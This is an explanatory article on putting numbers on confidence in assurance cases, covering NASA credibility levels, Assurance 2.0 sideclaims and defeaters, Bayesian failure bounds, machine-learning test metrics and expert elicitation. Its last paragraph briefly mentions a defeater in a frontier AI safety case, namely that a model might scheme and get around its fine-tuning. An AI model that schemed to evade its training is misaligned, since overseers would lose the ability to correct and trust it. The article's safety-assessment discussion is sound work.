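# Quantified confidence in assurance arguments

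## Graded scores, structured arguments and the proposal to join them

Quantified confidence in an assurance argument is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly an assessor believes a claim about a system, given a written argument for the claim and the evidence behind it. The claim may be that a train is safe, that a reactor's protection software almost never fails on demand, or that an AI model is fit to deploy. The practice draws on graded scores and assurance cases. Engineers who judge the credibility of a simulation often give it a graded score, which is a level on an ordered scale for each of several attributes, but the score doesn't include the reasons for it. Engineers who certify hazardous systems write an assurance case, which is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has some property such as safety, but a reader cannot tell from the argument how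 strong its reasons are. Putting numbers on the claims in an argument seems to provide both the reasons and their strength, though it could also combine the faults of the two methods.

### Graded scores

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains such a scale. NASA developed the standard in response to a 2004 report that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, so that people who base decisions on a simulation would know how far to rely on it.

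The current version grades a simulation at two points. When development ends, assessors grade five factors: the pedigree of the data behind the model, verification (whether the programmers implemented the model correctly), validation (whether its results agree with measurements), technical review, and the management of the work. Once someone has used the model to produce results, assessors grade six more factors, including the pedigree of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, and how well the analysts know which inputs strongly affect the results. Each factor gets a level from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4.

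For validation, level 1 requires only a sound conceptual model of the problem. Level 2 requires the results to agree with measurements from a similar system for at least some important quantities. At level 3, the results must agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment for all the important quantities. Level 4 requires agreement on every quantity, across the full operating range, in the real operating environment. (A more detailed simulation that has itself reached the level can replace the measurements.) A model that meets all but one of NASA's conditions for a level stays below it.

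A scale like this helps project managers decide where to spend money and effort. They set a threshold for each factor and use a bar chart of levels against thresholds to see where the work falls short. NASA also ties the rigour it expects to the stakes, using a five-by-five matrix that plots the consequence of a bad decision against the simulation's influence on that decision. The cases that call for the whole standard include a simulation that is the only information behind a decision that could kill someone.

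A level does not show why it was assigned. Two models may both receive validation level 2, one because nobody has measured the real system and the other because half of its important outputs disagree with the measurements. NASA (2026) accepts in its handbook to the standard that nobody can measure credibility directly. It tells assessors to accompany the levels with a summary of the evidence and rationale and a statement of their own role in building or using the model, which partly turns the scorecard into an argument.

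Grades also vary with the grader. NASA defines some of its terms numerically. For example, analysts know the sensitivity of "many" variables if they have studied between 20 and 50 percent of them. Much of the remaining wording needs judgement. Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, find the descriptive wording of a similar scale, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, obscure and liable to produce inconsistent criteria. Sandia National Laboratories uses that model for simulations of nuclear weapons. Its staff had already revised the scale twice, the second time to require an evaluation of the quality of the evidence, but *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reported continuing concerns about significant inconsistencies between assessments and about their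 apparent lack of impact.

The levels are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, and there is no set way to convert a level of technical review into a level of validation. NASA regards its factors as largely independent of one another and advises against combining or even comparing them. A manager choosing among several models may still want a single figure, and the obvious one is the mean, in which a strong factor makes up for a weak one.

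### Assurance cases

An assurance case starts from a claim, a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Its author breaks the claim into supporting subclaims, and those into further subclaims, down to the leaves, where the argument rests on evidence or an assumption. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the manifesto for a stricter style of assurance case of the same name, gives a small example in which the claim is that a test process is sound. The subclaims include that the oracle (whatever decides if a test has passed) is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software under test is the actual software.

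Those subclaims may all be true and the test process still unsound, because something else could have undermined it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a sideclaim, a statement of the conditions under which the reasoning step is valid. In this case, the sideclaim is that the subclaims cover every threat to the soundness of the process. It needs its own evidence, much like the evidence from a hazard analysis. The subclaims entail the claim if the sideclaim is true, but they only suggest it if nobody has established the sideclaim. A reader can then see exactly where the argument lacks support.

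A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step might be wrong. Suppose the evidence for the oracle is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since, that evidence has no bearing on the new ones, and the case has a gap even though nobody has found a fault in the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby call this undercutting defeat, and use the term rebutting defeater for evidence that contradicts the claim outright. They want authors to look for both and record the search in the case itself to counter confirmation bias, because people whose job is to build a case for a system tend to read the evidence in its favour.

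Engineers commonly draw these cases in one of two notations from the 1990s, either Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A claim, an argument step and a piece of evidence in CAE are called a goal, a strategy and a solution in GSN. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) preferred CAE partly because GSN does not officially let an author expand a justification into a side argument with its own support. However, version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) lets authors record disagreement through dialectic arguments, which set challenges against the claims they dispute.

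In either notation, a critic can identify the step they reject and say what evidence would change their mind, which nobody can do with a validation grade of 2. But the boxes look the same whether ten tests or ten thousand support a claim. After setting out what makes a case sound, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much confidence it gives and how much anyone needs. They point out that not every system needs the most demanding case, and that several safety standards already recognise this with Safety Integrity Levels from 1 to 4. These levels are also a graded scale, but they measure how much assurance to ask for. Lin and Dinh observe that an argument about a simulation's credibility relies heavily on expert opinion, and that experts with different backgrounds may find it expensive to agree.

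### Joining the two

Some proposals to join scores and arguments start from scores, and others start from arguments. Lin and Dinh start from maturity levels. They describe a simulation's adequacy by a scenario, a level of predictive capability, and a belief, stated as a probability, that the simulation reaches that level in that scenario. An argument connects the evidence to the level. A Bayesian network, which is a graph of uncertain variables with conditional probabilities, then combines the beliefs. Lin and Dinh tried the scheme on a simulation of the forces that floodwater exerts on structures, a concern for nuclear plants. The scheme keeps the grade but adds a stated degree of doubt and a link back to the evidence. It also needs prior probabilities, which Lin and Dinh concede nobody can know precisely, so they vary the inputs and accept the result as robust if it barely changes.

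People who write assurance cases start from the argument and assign confidences to its claims. *Assurance 2.0* includes a method for doing this, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to the most capable AI models, on the grounds that it is among the most developed methods available. The numbers are meant to help with comparisons before a deployment decision, even if the figure for the top claim can't be taken as an absolute probability. Whether they are worth the effort of producing them is an open question. The method is also not widely used. In a study that the paper cites, no more than two of 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

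The designers of Assurance 2.0 also hold that confidence does not reduce to one attribute or measurement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies a form of logic programming to Assurance 2.0 cases, repeats this view. The designers ask assessors to look at the case from a positive and a negative perspective and to consider the doubts that remain.

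### The crack detector

Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work for the assurance company DNV, illustrate their method with a machine-learning tool for finding cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool matches an expert who inspects the structure physically, close up, but the available test compared it with experts looking at the same images. The argument therefore substitutes the tested claim for the top claim. Substitution is one of the five kinds of step that Assurance 2.0 allows, and it always needs a justification.

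A simplified version has three parts below the top claim.

| Label | Role | Statement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subclaim | The detector matches experts on the test images | 0.95 |
| B | Subclaim | The test images resemble those met in service | 0.90 |
| S | Sideclaim | Experts do as well on images as at the structure itself | 0.60 |

Hafver and colleagues assign no numbers, so the confidences here are invented. They stay the same for every method that follows. The original also has more branches, including an assumption that the photographs cover at least the areas an inspector would have visited.

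The low figure for S reflects a defeater in the original, which is that experts might find more cracks in person than in images. If so, the detector could match the experts on every photograph and still miss cracks that an inspector on site would catch. Hafver and colleagues rate the top claim "uncertain" because of this doubt.

Now treat the three confidences as entries on a scorecard and take the plain average:

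(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.82

With this average, a project with a pass mark of 0.80 would accept the detector, and someone who saw only the average could not tell this case from one in which every part was at 0.82. If the assessor became certain that S was false, the test on images would no longer support the top claim, yet the average would fall only to 0.62.

Reporting the three figures separately, as NASA does with its factors, would show which one is low but not what kind of weakness it is. A counts as evidence for the top claim only if S holds, so improving the detector's performance on the test images will not fix a weakness in S. Addressing that weakness requires a trial that compares what experts find at real structures with what they find in photographs. A useful method should help the detector's owner decide whether to pay for that trial.

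Four questions follow, to put to each method in turn.

1. Can a decision-maker compare results and trade them against cost? The detector's owner might want to know whether the site trial would buy more confidence than a larger set of test images.
2. Can a reader see and challenge the reasons? Anyone who doubts S should be able to find it, inspect the evidence for it, change the figure and follow the effect upwards.
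3. Does one weak part show? The plain average fails here.
4. Is it clear what the number means and where it came from? As Hafver and colleagues point out, a number does not reveal how somebody assigned it. The 0.60 for S could summarise a trial with forty inspectors, or it could be one engineer's hunch.

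## Deciding what the number is supposed to measure

Before combining the confidences in an argument, an assessor has to decide what they are probabilities of. A figure of 0.999 for a reactor's protection software could mean that the software works on 999 occasions out of 1,000, or that the assessor is 99.9 percent sure it has no dangerous fault. One argument can contain both kinds of number, and converting one into the other requires further assumptions.

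### Probabilities inside and outside the claim

Engineers often express a safety requirement as a probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The claim "the shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands" contains a probability, but it is still either true or false. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call an assessment internal when the argument itself establishes such a figure, usually from test results and a statistical theory. In an external assessment, somebody judges from outside the argument how likely its claims are to be true. The top claim may then contain no probability, as in "the software has no critical faults". Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone defending a reliability figure to put it in the top claim and argue for it there.

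*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates the difference between a forecast and confidence in it with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past records show that such predictions fail one time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add that they are 95 percent confident. The paper treats the 95 percent as a property of the forecasting process and its rationale, separate from any probability in the forecast itself. Safety assessors can't build up such a record as easily, though, because they don't find out every day whether they were right.

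A confidence figure also means little without the exact wording of its claim. An AI developer might struggle to justify much confidence that a model poses no cyber risk at all, but could be more confident in a weaker claim, such as that the chance of harm above a stated number of lives lost or dollars is at most some percentage.

"95 percent confident that the failure rate is below x" combines an internal figure, x, with an external one, 95 percent. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know how likely it is to fail next time, which depends on both. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case. Call the claimed limit b and the doubt about it d. If the claim is true, the failure probability is at most b. If it is false, the system might fail every time. So:

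probability of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − d) × b + d × 1 = b + d − bd

With a limit of 0.001 and a doubt of 0.05, this comes to about 0.051, or 51 times the claimed limit. To guarantee 0.001 overall, the expert could argue for a stricter limit of 0.0001, but would need 99.91 percent confidence in it.

Few people would expect a carefully built system to fail every time, even if the claim about it is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, therefore let the assessor cap the probability of failure in that case. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is no more than one in a billion, and sets the cap at one in 1,000. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of that bound comes from the 1 percent of doubt,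 so proving an even stricter claim with the same confidence would barely change it.

Experts' judgements show a milder form of this effect. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it failed on fewer than one demand in 100. But the average failure probability implied by their judgements was right at that limit, because the small chance that the function was much worse pulled the average up.

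Deriving a failure rate from a claim that contains no probability, such as "no critical faults", takes a different calculation, because a faulty system may run for years before anything triggers the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubt about the claim by the probability that a faulty system fails on a given demand. With 90 percent confidence that there are no critical faults, and evidence that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 demands, the probability of failure on a given demand is below 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000.

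### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random variation in the world, such as in the number of sensors that fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge, such as not knowing whether a set of tests establishes what it seems to. A claimed failure rate describes random variation, while confidence in the claim describes the assessor's knowledge, so more testing can raise the confidence without changing the system.

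Bloomfield and colleagues recall that some software experts once rejected failure rates for programs, arguing that a program given the same inputs in the same circumstances always fails in the same way. The answer, they note, is that nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause a failure or when they will turn up.

The mathematics of probability is the same for both kinds of uncertainty. But according to *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), only its use for imperfect knowledge is controversial. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) reports a common argument for belief functions, which is that probability theory does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

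*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) contrasts two statistical meanings of "95 percent confidence". In classical statistics, it describes the test procedure. If the true failure probability were above the limit, a test run of the chosen length would be free of failures at most 5 percent of the time. For a limit of one in 1,000, reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 independent demands without a failure. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, updates it on the test results, and ends with a probability that the claim is true. Only the Bayesian number can be given for a claim that is not based on repeated tests.

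The starting distribution is hard to justify, so the paper uses the one that gives the lowest confidence among those consistent with what the assessor is prepared to assert. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies the same approach to doubtful data. If assessors know that two failures occurred but not which kinds they were, they calculate the confidence for each possible split between the kinds and use the lowest.

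Sideclaim S, that experts do as well on images as at the structure, involves both kinds of uncertainty. Inspectors differ in skill, and light, rust and paint differ from one structure to the next, so results would vary from trial to trial even if everyone knew the long-run average. The 0.60 is the assessor's probability that S is true. It doesn't measure the variation between trials, the share of cracks that show up in photographs, or the share of inspectors who do as well from a desk. If experts found only 60 percent as many cracks in images as at the structure, S would be plainly false and confidence in it should be close to 0. A good site trial would move the assessor's probability towards 0 or 1 without changing how well inspectors perform.

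### What could make a confidence right or wrong

A probability of this kind is called subjective because it expresses a person's degree of belief. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state that confidences in an assurance case are judgements rather than measurements, and preferably judgements that a group has agreed on by a rational method. Although they are subjective, some of these numbers are better than others.

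The weakest test is coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. An assessor who gives S 0.60 must give its negation 0.40, and cannot give "A and S are both true" more than 0.60. Breaking these rules is a mistake whatever the facts are. But 0.05 or 0.99 for S would be just as coherent, so an assessor cannot use this test to choose a figure.

An assessor is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the claims they rate at 0.90 turn out to be true, about 60 percent of those they rate at 0.60, and so on. Calibration can only be judged over many claims, so if S proved false, that alone would not show that 0.60 was a bad judgement. Calibration isn't enough either. An assessor who rated every claim at the overall share of true claims would be perfectly calibrated, but their ratings wouldn't help anyone tell a strong claim from a weak one. A useful assessor also gives higher numbers to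 the claims that later prove true.

Safety claims are hard to test with either check. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 37 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that its failure rate is lower. For a claimed rate of one in a billion, a comparable test could take longer than the whole fleet's service life. Each test would also settle only one claim, and it would take more than a hundred settled claims to distinguish an assessor whose "95 percent" claims are true 95 percent of the time from one whose claims are true 90 percent of the time.

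Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have proved wrong, and how badly. Such a record would at least show whether 99 percent is a believable confidence level for a given industry. They also calculate that an assessor who starts 80 percent confident that a system's risk of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per demand needs to see about 1,000 accident-free demands before the worst-case risk on the next demand falls to one in 10,000. For most assurance cases, nobody has shown that the assessors are well calibrated, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different assessors may give very different figures.

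### Undefined terms

Checking a confidence against the outcome also requires agreement on what would make the claim true. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, complain that none of the earlier methods they discuss defined what it means for a claim to be true, for a conclusion to follow from its premises, or for evidence to support a claim. Each expert who supplies a number therefore relies on their own definition, so the numbers are not comparable.

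Their own definitions come from model theory, a branch of logic that studies when sentences are true. A "model" here is a description of the relevant part of the world, including the system, its engineering records and its surroundings.

| Term | Meaning in plain words | Example from the crack detector |
|---|---|---|
| True | The claim holds in the description that fits the actual system and its surroundings | Experts really do as well on images |
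| Evidence | A statement that somebody has established by examining the system or its records | The detector's score on the test images |
| Context | Definitions and assumptions that limit which descriptions count | What counts as a crack |
| Sound rule | A step whose conclusion is true whenever its premises are, in every description that counts | If A, B and S hold, so does the top claim |
| Belief | The probability that a claim is true, given the context and the evidence | 0.60 for S |

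A conclusion follows from its premises if a sound rule connects them, and evidence supports a claim by serving as a premise. Under these definitions, doubt arises because assessors know only part of the description, so they cannot tell for certain whether the claim holds in it. The definitions also make bad steps easier to spot. For example, "Senior developers wrote the code" does not establish "the software meets its safety requirements", because senior developers make mistakes too. If the evidence is a passed test, Nešić and colleagues require the argument's author to argue separately that the testing tool worked and that the tests covered enough, whereas earlier methods combined these doubts into a single figure.

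The definitions help less with making numbers comparable. They assume that every claim could be translated into a formal language, but Nešić and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this, and real claims are still worded as loosely as before. Suppose two assessors both expect experts to find about 92 percent as many cracks in images as at the structure. One takes "as well" to allow a gap of ten percentage points and gives S a confidence of 0.85. The other allows two points and gives it 0.20. They disagree only about what S means, which they could fix by writing the permitted gap into the claim. Nešić and colleagues also leave some inputs to their calculation, and the threshold for accepting a claim, to human judgement. They allow full belief in a rule that a standard prescribes if the case is meant to show compliance with that standard. That is reasonable for a claim of compliance, but it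 doesn't show that following the standard makes a system safe.

### The knowledge behind the number

Two assessors could agree on exactly what S means and both give it 0.60, even though one has much stronger background knowledge than the other. Hafver and colleagues raise this objection, drawing on Terje Aven's work in risk analysis. They argue that any probability rests on background knowledge that may be strong or weak, so a reader needs a separate, qualitative judgement of that knowledge. Calculating confidence up through the argument combines the numbers but omits these judgements, which makes it unclear how far anyone can trust the result. They also worry that a probability suggests more precision than the knowledge can support, and they prefer to grade the knowledge itself.

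Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, give an example of the harm that vague words can do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, planners described the prospects as a "fair chance", and people interpreted the phrase differently, which contributed to the failure. A number would have exposed the disagreement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a similar benefit from quantification. It found credible figures hard to produce, but suggests that estimating them could improve the case.

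This is a good answer to the charge that numbers are worse than words, since "fairly confident" hides the state of the evidence as much as 0.60 does. But it doesn't answer Aven's point, because the planners could have agreed on 30 percent and still not known whether it came from a careful study or a guess.

A defender of probability can reply that the difference does appear in the probabilities the assessor would hold after seeing new evidence. If the 0.60 for S is one engineer's hunch, a site trial could easily move it to 0.95 or 0.10. If it already reflects a trial with forty inspectors whose results fell close to the permitted gap, another trial of the same size would probably move it much less. The reply is sound, but it means that a single figure isn't enough for the detector's owner, who has to decide whether to pay for the trial. The trial could well change the decision to accept the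 detector if the 0.60 is only a hunch, but if it already reflects results from forty inspectors, the owner might do better to spend the money on sharper photographs.

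## Putting a number on a piece of evidence

Calculating confidence starts at the leaves of the argument, where an assessor has to turn a test report, an analysis or an expert's opinion into a probability. People rarely find what they want to know in a test report, so Bloomfield and Rushby divide the job into two steps.

### From the measurement to its meaning

The measured claim describes the evidence, and the useful claim is what that evidence means for this system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers test software against its requirements and record how much of its decision logic the tests exercised. The measured claim is that the tests reached a specified level of coverage. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as a disabled debugging routine that a later fault could activate. A theory of testing has to connect the two claims. It applies only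 if the engineers measured coverage on the compiled code that runs, not on the source code, and a sideclaim records this condition.

An assessor normally gives the measured claim a confidence of 1, because it only reports a result. The doubt comes in at the next step:

confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the sideclaim

The vertical bar means "given". An assessor who puts 0.95 on the first factor and 0.98 on the sideclaim multiplies them to get 0.93. In an earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby also let the assessor make a single judgement that takes the sideclaim into account. Either approach works, but an assessor who lowers the first factor because of a worry about the sideclaim, and then multiplies by the confidence in the sideclaim, counts the same worry twice.

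Stating the measured claim exactly can change the conclusion. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures covered only planes that had survived, so the measured claim was that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home. Planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back. Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the engines rather than the fuselage, even though the fuselage had more holes.

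For the crack detector, the measured claim is a score, such as the share of expert-marked cracks that the detector found. Subclaim A is slightly stronger, because it also requires the images to be new to the detector and the experts' marks to be a fair standard. B and S have to support the much larger inference from the test images to a real structure.

### Strong evidence and probable claims

The probability of a claim C given the evidence E, written P(C|E), is called the posterior. It depends on the evidence and also on the prior, P(C), which is how probable the assessor thought the claim was beforehand. A high posterior may therefore owe very little to the evidence. To see how much the evidence contributed, Bloomfield and Rushby turn to confirmation measures, including one that I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

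Good's measure = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

The ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the two likelihoods are equal, the measure is zero and the evidence does not help decide whether the claim is true.

Suppose the detector's developer could test it on easy images, mostly of wide, well-lit cracks, or on hard ones. A mediocre detector would often pass the easy test too. The figures below are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10.

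| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if A is true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of passing if A is false | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Good's measure after a pass | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Assessor's prior for A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Posterior for A after a pass | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the easy images, the posterior is (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.45) = 0.95. Both assessors report 0.95 for A, but the one with the easy images was already at 0.90 before the test. A sceptic who started at 0.50 and saw only the easy test would end at 0.68.

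Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the standard example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. If 1 percent of the population has the disease, a positive result has a Good's measure of 1, far above that of the easy images, yet the chance that the patient is ill is only about 9 percent. People asked for this probability answer 85 percent on average. One explanation is that they are judging how strongly the result supports the diagnosis rather than how probable the diagnosis is. If so, an engineer asked for the probability of a claim may instead report how strongly the test supports it.

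Assurance 2.0 uses both quantities. A confirmation measure helps reviewers decide whether to accept the evidence, and would expose the easy test. Once they have accepted the evidence, they pass the posterior up the argument, because the calculation above the leaf needs the probability that the claim is true. Good's measure doesn't give that probability, as the medical test shows. But the posterior depends on the assessor's prior, so anyone who sees only the 0.95 for A cannot tell which test it came from. A case should therefore record the prior and Good's measure beside the posterior.

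The acceptance step is also fairly loose. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want a numerical measure to be a rigid criterion, and they let reviewers apply the idea informally. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an AI model's cyber risks and found no threshold for sufficient evidence and no procedure for obtaining the probabilities. They suggest that both depend on the system and its risks.

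The measures help with choosing evidence even without a threshold. Keynes's measure, log [P(C|E) / P(C)], must equal log [P(E|C) / P(E)], so asking an assessor for all four probabilities can reveal inconsistent judgements. The same mathematics shows that a second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be surprising unless the claim were true. After a detector has passed a test on one set of photographs, another pass on similar photographs is unsurprising and adds little. A different kind of check, such as cutting into the structure to look for missed cracks, could add much more.

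### Turning test counts into confidence

A success rate isn't a confidence, although test results may look like the most objective source of leaf numbers. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) use a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a recall (the share of real objects it finds) of 95.66 percent. They convert these counts into a belief of about 0.956 in the claim about the model's performance, with almost no uncertainty.

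The recall describes the detector, though, and confidence in a claim about it depends on what the claim requires. Suppose every possible recall was equally likely beforehand and each cone is an independent trial. The same counts then give very different confidences:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 94 percent of cones | over 0.999 |
| The detector finds at least 95 percent of cones | about 0.93 |
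| The detector finds at least 96 percent of cones | about 0.18 |

The claim therefore has to include a required recall before the counts can be used to quantify confidence in it. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements, or how to choose suitable target values.

All three confidences also depend on the assumption that the test cones were a fair sample of those on the road. Counts from the test set cannot establish this, so Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add extra uncertainty by hand, for reasons such as limited knowledge of the dataset's quality. They choose the amount by judgement, so even this leaf number is partly an expert estimate.

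### Representative data

Herd and Burton (2024) explain in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that a machine-learning model's test score is only as good as the test data, which are only as good as the developers' description of the environment and the task. Developers measure a failure rate on a finite sample and treat it as roughly equal to the failure rate in operation. This estimate is uncertain because they don't know how much the two rates differ.

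Herd and Burton's remedy is to discount a metric in the light of other evidence. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Herd works, describes a result in which a measured recall of 98 percent became a cautious estimate of 96 percent, then about 95 percent once the calculation included the model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its success rate). Lowering the estimate is sensible, but calibration measured on the same images would have the same blind spots as the recall. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) acknowledges the related problem that the assumption of independent evidence often fails when several metrics rely on one dataset or model.

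Splitting the data by situation can reveal some of the gaps. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested an object detector on a large public set of driving images. The detector found about 65 percent of the people overall and about the same share in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure looked very certain because it came from more than 24,000 people, but hardly any of them were in fog. CUBICS keeps a separate estimate for each situation and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

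The estimates for rare situations depend more on the starting assumption, or prior. Moving from a pessimistic to an optimistic prior raised the estimate for fog from 0.22 to 0.28, while the estimate for clear daylight stayed at 0.65. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation and that the situations are labelled correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-daylight results as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. People in the same photograph also share the same fog, so 22 people may provide less information than 22 independent trials.

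The crack detector's owner could do the same for B by sorting the test images by rust, paint and lighting. The counts would show which combinations the test had barely covered, though only for conditions that somebody had listed. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) goes further and uses a Bayesian network to put a number on whether the training data are appropriate. By its definition, a dataset is complete if it includes representative instances of the relevant scenarios, so somebody still has to judge what is representative.

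Operational data can correct a bad judgement about the test set. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues monitor their cone detector in groups of ten video frames and record a violation for any frame in which it misses at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises slowly while there are no violations and falls at once when there is one. They assume that the groups are independent, although consecutive seconds of one drive usually share the same weather and road layout. They ran the experiment in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. Outside a simulator, someone has to supply the right answers. For the crack detector, that would mean inspecting photographed structures up close, which is essentially the site trial that the owner is already considering for S.

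### Experts and word scales

Many leaves have no counts to base a number on. If nobody has run the site trial, the figure for S has to come from people who know how inspectors work. Some methods let experts answer in words and then convert the words into numbers. In a scheme by Denney, Pai and Habli that Herd and Burton describe, experts choose one of five levels from very low to very high, and each level corresponds to an interval between 0 and 1.

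Words may be easier to choose than decimals, but a coarse scale loses distinctions that matter for safety. If five terms divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, "very high" would cover both 0.81 and 0.999, although the first leaves 190 times as much doubt as the second. Whoever chooses the interval for each term also decides, in effect, how much confidence is attributed to the experts.

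There is little evidence about how accurate such judgements are. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA. Only two came with data from people, one from an experiment and the other from a survey.

Cyra and Górski ran the experiment on their own method, which converts a five-point word scale into numbers and combines them with a different rule for each type of argument step. They divided 31 Master's students into three groups and gave each group a different type of step. The students judged how strong the reasoning was, chose weights for the premises, and then rated the conclusion based on premise ratings they were given. Some ratings were repeats, so Cyra and Górski could measure how consistent each student was.

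| Comparison | Typical difference, in scale categories (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| A student's first and repeated ratings of the same conclusion | 0.62 to 1.03 |
| A student's rating and the method's result | 0.66 to 1.10 |

The ranges cover the three types of step. If the five levels were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a difference of one category would be 0.25. An assessor as inconsistent as these students could rate S at 0.60 one day and at 0.35 or 0.85 the next without learning anything new.

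Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging because the method matched the students' ratings about as closely as the students matched their own. But Cyra and Górski used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it, so it may fit these examples better than new ones. Their papers do not mention setting aside any data for testing. The students judged only five example steps of each type, and experienced assessors might have judged them differently. The comparison also measures only agreement with the students, who could all have been wrong. To test accuracy, the experimenters would have needed claims whose truth they could check.

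Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts about a method in which assessors answer set questions about each type of evidence and a tool calculates the confidence. After watching a presentation, four experts strongly agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

Graydon and Holloway give two reasons for treating this as weak support. Study participants sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, and the papers mention no precaution against this. There is also no reason to think that experts can tell how accurate a method is without data on its past results. Their experience qualifies them to judge whether the questions are sensible and the tool is usable, but not how often claims that the tool rates at 90 percent turn out to be true.

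### Language models as the experts

Barrett and colleagues tried to make expert estimates more reproducible by replacing the experts with a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds, regardless of whether those answers were accurate.

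The procedure was tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since settled. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though some of the human forecasts had more than six months of extra information. The copies also tended to be wrong on questions where they disagreed more, although this pattern just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

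This is better evidence than the survey or the student experiment because it compares probabilities with what happened. But the panel's probabilities were also less extreme than those on Metaculus. Such caution can improve calibration while making it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in a safety case about cyber misuse was to be sustained. The standard deviations over ten independent runs were only four to seven percentage points. Seven of the defeaters averaged between 62 and 73 percent. The eighth, that a model might scheme and get around its fine-tuning, averaged 19 percent.

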